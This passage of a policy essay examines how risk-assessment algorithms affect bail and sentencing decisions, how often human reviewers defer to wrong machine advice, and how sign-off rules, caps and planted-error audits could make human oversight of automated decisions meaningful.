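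Some anecdotal evidence supports the idea of cover. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City, after bail reform there, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail had gone against the risk assessment. A recommendation may protect an official who follows it, but an official who ignores it may be more exposed to blame than if there had been no recommendation.

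Kentucky judges' protection from blame came more from the legislature than from the formula. For years, judges had been able to hear that most defendants weren't high risk, and they had set money bail for most of them anyway. The study has no data on deliberation because nobody recorded the length or content of the phone calls.

### Less money bail, but not many more releases

After the law passed, judges still required money bail from roughly half of the people the law recommended releasing without it. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who studied the law before Albright did, found that its effects also faded. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by 2016.

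Stevenson also found that the number of people released from jail rose much less than the number who received lenient bail. This can happen because many people given money bail pay it. Suppose that of 100 defendants, 31 get lenient bail and 45 of the other 69 pay, so 76 go home and 24 stay in jail. The law then moves 15 people from money bail to lenient bail, but 12 of them would have paid anyway, so the number in jail falls only to 21. Those 12 are spared an expense, which matters if they are poor.

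If the recommendation gave judges lasting protection from blame, it is odd that the effect faded. Perhaps they found that voters still blamed them when a released defendant committed a crime. Or they may have been attentive to the law for a while and then returned to old habits. Kentucky also replaced the formula in July 2013, which makes the later years harder to compare with those Albright studied.

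In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac report that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. A summary, the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, attributes this to political pressure on judges who must win or keep their seats. That explanation fits the evidence from elections, but it doesn't account for why judges in the same state, under the same system, differed so much.

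### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia gave judges risk scores for a different decision, sentencing people convicted of felonies, because the state wanted to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges did change their sentences but that the scores led to no detectable fall in incarceration or improvement in public safety. An earlier version of the paper reported that people with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

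So the scores mostly changed which defendants went to prison and for how long. This fits Albright's explanation, because a low score can protect a lenient judge from blame, while a high score makes leniency look reckless. But judges may also have believed that the scores predicted risk accurately.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) reports that Stevenson and Doleac found judges less willing to follow the scores when these led to harsh recommendations for young defendants or lenient ones for older defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so a formula that only predicts crime will recommend harsher treatment for them, but many judges see youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who overrides a harsh recommendation for a 19-year-old takes on more personal risk to show restraint, and fear of blame can't explain that choice.

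### How many people could go home?

The case for letting an algorithm decide rests largely on a simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They estimated that an algorithm choosing whom to jail could reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime, or reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as judges did.

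Such an algorithm is hard to test because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and the strict ones release 80. The algorithm can pick ten more people to jail from the lenient judges' 90, and the researchers can then look up how the remaining 80 behaved. If they committed fewer crimes than the 80 the strict judges released, the algorithm chose better.

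*Man and machine* (2026) reviews research that suggests why judges do badly in this comparison. Judges release defendants with a 75 per cent risk of crime at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jail additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than concentrating on the most dangerous. So even if fear of blame makes judges stricter, it may not make them more careful about whom they jail.

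The simulation puts the algorithm in charge, whereas real judges can ignore it. Albright raises this objection, and the results in Kentucky and Virginia show how much it matters. Someone who favours algorithms could reply that the judges are then the problem. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, an NBER paper by the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they could overrule it.

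That reply is strong if preventing misconduct is the only aim, but weaker if judges also have other aims, as Virginia's judges seem to have had with young offenders. Judges were also more likely to override the algorithm when it favoured detention. They released 54 per cent of the high-risk defendants it would have detained, but detained 12 per cent of the low-risk defendants it would have released. Fear of blame should have produced the opposite pattern. Perhaps these judges knew something about the defendants that the algorithm didn't, though for most judges this evidently wasn't enough to outperform it.

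Careless discretion also occurs outside the courts. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a test rating applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Workers hired with the help of the test stayed about 25 per cent longer. Managers could still hire whomever they liked, and the 445 managers studied often passed over a better-rated applicant for a worse one. If they did so because they had noticed something the test missed, the managers who did it most should have made better hires. Instead, their hires left sooner, and the researchers found no sign that those hires were more productive. The study wasn't an experiment, and some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only after the green ones turned them down, since the data don't include job offers. Still, it is good evidence that overruling a machine often reflects bias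 or a mistake, even when nothing stops a manager from thinking carefully.

### Race and the risk score

Pilar Weiss, who directs the Community Justice Exchange, told The Intercept that risk assessments are "flawed, racist, classist tools". They rely on criminal records, which reflect whom the police choose to arrest as well as who commits crimes. In Kentucky's formula, a pending case was worth seven points, while a past conviction for a violent crime was worth one. A defendant with a pending case, a missed court date, a minor conviction, a history of drug use and no steady income would score 14, which is high risk, without ever having been convicted of a felony. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, more of the people there will have records like this.

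Kleinberg and colleagues reply that an algorithm could achieve the gains in their simulation while reducing racial disparities. Without the algorithm, judges would still make the decisions, and they may be biased themselves. Albright has also found that judges in Kentucky overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

But the reply describes what an algorithm could do if its designers aimed for that result and judges followed the algorithm. In Virginia, Stevenson found racial disparities in both the score and judges' use of it, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). A reformer would need to check the score and the overrides separately, because a fair score can't help a Black defendant if the judge overrides it.

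### Which choice used to be costly?

Whether automation makes decisions harsher depends partly on which choice people had reason to avoid before. Michigan's examiners disliked finding fraud, and their reluctance protected claimants until software took over the task. In Kentucky, judges risked blame for releasing someone, so sharing that blame helped defendants. The effect would probably be similar for parole boards and for psychiatrists deciding whether to discharge a patient, since both may be blamed for a release that goes wrong.

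The effect also depends on what the machine recommends. Kentucky's legislature could have attached almost any advice to the same scores. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing, and that a cut-off of 2 would have made the recommendations harsher than the judges' own decisions. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement made its own risk tool harsher by removing release recommendations. Release rates fell by half, according to research by David Hausman that Albright cites. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

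Even tools that reformers promote as a way to release more people can make harsh recommendations. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 counties use, scores defendants on nine factors. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from the assessment's first randomised trial and concluded that the recommendations might be unnecessarily severe, unless one considers a new crime much worse than jailing someone needlessly. A 2025 study in *Man and machine* compared the assessment's recommendations with the decisions of judges working alone. The assessment wrongly classed more people as likely reoffenders than the judges did and recommended cash bail more often than necessary, so a judge who wanted to release those people would have risked more blame with the software than without it.

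## Whether a required human sign-off restores deliberation

Kentucky's judges could overrule the risk formula, and many lawmakers want a person to have that power over every serious automated decision. The usual rule is human sign-off, which means a person must formally approve what a machine proposes. If it works, someone again has to spend time on the case and answer for the result, which restores some of the personal burden that software removed.

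### What the rules assume

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, and others let officials depart from its advice. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which reviewers can overrule the software, understand how it works and weigh all relevant information.

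Green argues that policies requiring human sign-off assume people can spot a bad recommendation, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't. A nominal reviewer may be enough to get around a ban on solely automated decisions, and giving officials real discretion doesn't help if they use it in the wrong cases. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate. Training and explanations don't reliably solve the problem. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted despite explicit instructions to check the machine, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

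Green also thinks that the promise of a human reviewer makes governments too willing to adopt bad software. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, at sentencing, partly because judges could overrule it. The court upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. He points out that if scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them.

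He would instead require the agency to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the agency's reviewers can oversee it, and then to get public approval before using it.

The evidence shows that review can't be assumed to work, but it doesn't show that review always fails. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff overrode many of their software's errors. Physicians in the Texas Medicare pilot also approved many requests that had failed at first.

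### Blame without control

Green also objects that sign-off shifts blame from the leaders who chose the software to the staff who operate it. Elish (2019) makes a similar argument in *Moral Crumple Zones*, which sets out the idea behind Yeung's warning. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the system by putting the blame on the nearest human.

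One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started it but kept the reactor running.

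The operators made the accident worse, but they wouldn't have known how much water was in the reactor even if they had been more afraid of blame. Someone who approves fraud findings is in a similar position if the screen shows only the software's conclusion.

In Australia, by contrast, no human reviewed most of the averaged debts, and the Royal Commission mainly criticized senior officials and ministers. Having no junior reviewer to blame may have made it harder for them to escape responsibility.

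### How readily people give way

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people's resistance to bad advice in a simulated drone war. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

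| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the online experiment, people changed their identification 68 per cent of the time when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65 per cent of the time when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

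Participants did have some reason to defer to a machine that seemed competent when they were only half sure of their memory. The task was hard, nobody told them whether they had been right, and they didn't know that the advice was random. If the machine had been more accurate than they were, deferring would have saved lives. But the experiment shows that people defer without knowing whether the machine is reliable.

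It also contains a sign of restraint that is not visible in the headline figures. People who had first seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first seen enemies, so the robot could talk people out of killing more easily than into it.

How far people defer to AI seems to depend on what they know about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people overconfident in AI. But switching is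 only a mistake when the advice is wrong, so these estimates are a better measure of how easily AI sways people than of automation bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

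West Point's training may explain part of the gap between the cadets and the public. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice, while the public scored 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, but it may also partly reflect timing, since the cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

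Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is probably misleading as evidence that distrust is a bigger problem than deference, because the researchers seem to have included rounds in which a cadet was right from the start, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, which is close to the 516 rounds they analysed.

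### When the machine gives reasons

Identifying an aircraft has a correct answer, but many decisions about whether to harm someone also involve a moral judgment. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. The others also heard answers that mostly went against accepted norms, either from six actors on a video call, from an AI that gave answers without explanation, or from an AI that added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. The "AI" was a set of recordings.

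The AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the six actors did, and much more than the AI that gave only answers. The average scores were 1.23, 1.12 and 1.56, in that order, on an index where lower scores mean more conformity. People who heard the actors often conformed only in public, since 56 per cent of their spoken answers differed from their private written ones. The figure was 2.6 per cent for the AI that gave reasons, so those participants seem to have been persuaded.

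Being persuaded by an argument is a kind of deliberation, so this isn't simply automation bias. Because the actors gave no reasons, the study doesn't show whether the same arguments would have worked as well coming from a person. The worry for human sign-off is that software recommendations usually come with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads nothing else sees only reasons to agree.

### Trained reviewers and wrong advice

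Experts catch more of a machine's errors than novices do, but not enough to make sign-off safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

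Training in AI didn't protect doctors either. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice that some of the physicians received, and those physicians scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx reports a gap of 14 percentage points, with the group given sound advice scoring 84.9 per cent.

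Studies in more realistic settings are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't and found them nearly indistinguishable, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, none of the people a robot advised on an ethical decision described following it blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. But people may not notice when they are being influenced. Venerina and colleagues cite research in which people underestimated how much ChatGPT's moral advice had affected them.

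### Deciding before seeing the answer

The best-tested measure meant to make review genuine is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's proposal. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants with support from a supposed AI. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterward.

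Deciding before seeing an AI's answer doesn't always keep people from deferring to it. Everyone in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments decided first, and most still deferred. Doctors did better in an experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

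When the AI was wrong, physicians who had the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported the AI, and in 2 of 25 if they saw no such support. A citation that looks relevant can reassure a reviewer who hasn't checked whether it supports the answer, much as Maven's recommendation may have seemed to confirm the old database entry for the school in Minab.

The order may matter less when the advice is good. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But deciding first also leaves a record of how often the reviewer alone would have reached the software's decision. Few organisations would volunteer for this, probably because the reviewer has to do the work that the software was supposed to save.

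### Reasons, caps, second reviewers and contact

The other measures have less evidence. Requiring written reasons should help if it makes people feel answerable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Requiring a written reason is only one way to make people answerable, and a reviewer can now ask a chatbot to write it.

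Rules like Kentucky's, which require a written reason only from those who depart from the recommendation, make agreement the easy option. A better rule would require a written reason for every harmful decision and tie it to a definite standard, so that "I agree with the system" would not be enough. Obama's 2013 guidance set such a standard by requiring near certainty that civilians would not be harmed.

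A cap on cases per hour would rule out the fastest rubber-stamping. At 12 cases an hour, no Cigna doctor could sign tens of thousands of denials in a month. But a cap doesn't ensure that reviewers use the time it gives them. The officer in Gaza who described 20-second checks could probably have taken longer, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such rapid approvals were probably wrong. There seems to be no good experiment on whether reviewers under a cap use the extra minutes to look for reasons to refuse.

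Adding a second reviewer may improve safety less than expected. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulated flight task followed wrong automated instructions as often as people working alone, possibly because each member relied on the other to check.

Contact with the person affected can reveal facts missing from the file, as it did for some claimants in Michigan, and an interview decided the one case that Uber won on this point. It is less clear whether contact also works by making harm more distressing, given what drone operators did in Kherson. Contact is impossible before an air strike.

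### Planting errors

An organisation can measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Suppose a welfare agency includes 50 accusations it knows to be false in a batch of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer rejects only five of them. The reviewer has approved 90 per cent of the planted errors, even if the approval log records that a person reviewed all 1,000 cases. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because someone who normally catches 30 per cent of errors would catch five or fewer out of 50 less than once in a thousand tests.

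The result also helps to interpret the 950 real cases. If two reviewers each correctly rejected eight of them, their logs would look identical without the planted errors.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, of 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Real errors caught | 8 | 8 |
| Estimated real errors in the batch | 80 | 9 |
| Estimated real errors that passed | 72 | 1 |

The estimates assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. An agency could inflate its reviewers' scores by planting obvious errors, such as an accusation against a newborn baby. An agency running this test would also need to count how many sound cases each reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches all 50 planted errors, and it must remove the planted cases before anyone receives a false accusation.

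The medical trials with wrong advice were tests of this kind, and airports run them routinely, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 30 per cent of targets when targets appeared in 1 per cent of images, but only 7 per cent when they appeared in half. This suggests that a reviewer whose software is nearly always right will miss many of its few mistakes. It also means that a test with many planted errors may overstate how well the same person does in ordinary work.

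Green wants agencies to produce this sort of evidence before they rely on human review. Producing it costs little compared with hiring more reviewers, but a bad result would be awkward for an organisation that has told a court or regulator that people make its decisions.

### When extra effort does harm

Some people object that forced effort tires reviewers and delays help. The best-known evidence on tiredness is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65 per cent again after a food break. If tired judges fall back on refusal, making them work harder on every case could hurt the prisoners they see last. But critics found that the order of cases wasn't random and that prisoners without lawyers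 tended to come at the end of a session, so fatigue probably explains much less of the drop than it first seemed to.

The evidence on delay is firmer. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. Medicare's new reviews also delayed treatment in Washington State. A doctor who spends longer on each case sees fewer patients, and studies of the doctor's accuracy don't count those still waiting.

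More review can also make decisions worse when the software outperforms the reviewer, as it did most of the bail judges in the NBER study. There is no reason to expect a longer form would have improved their judgment.

An agency can avoid much of the delay by requiring sign-off only for decisions that hurt someone. Software could then approve a treatment or clear a claimant at once, while a person would have to sign off on any denial or accusation. Reviewers would also have fewer cases, so they could spend longer on each. But denials rose when UnitedHealthcare tested a similar arrangement, so an agency that tried it would need to check whether its reviewers had started to treat every case they received as suspect.
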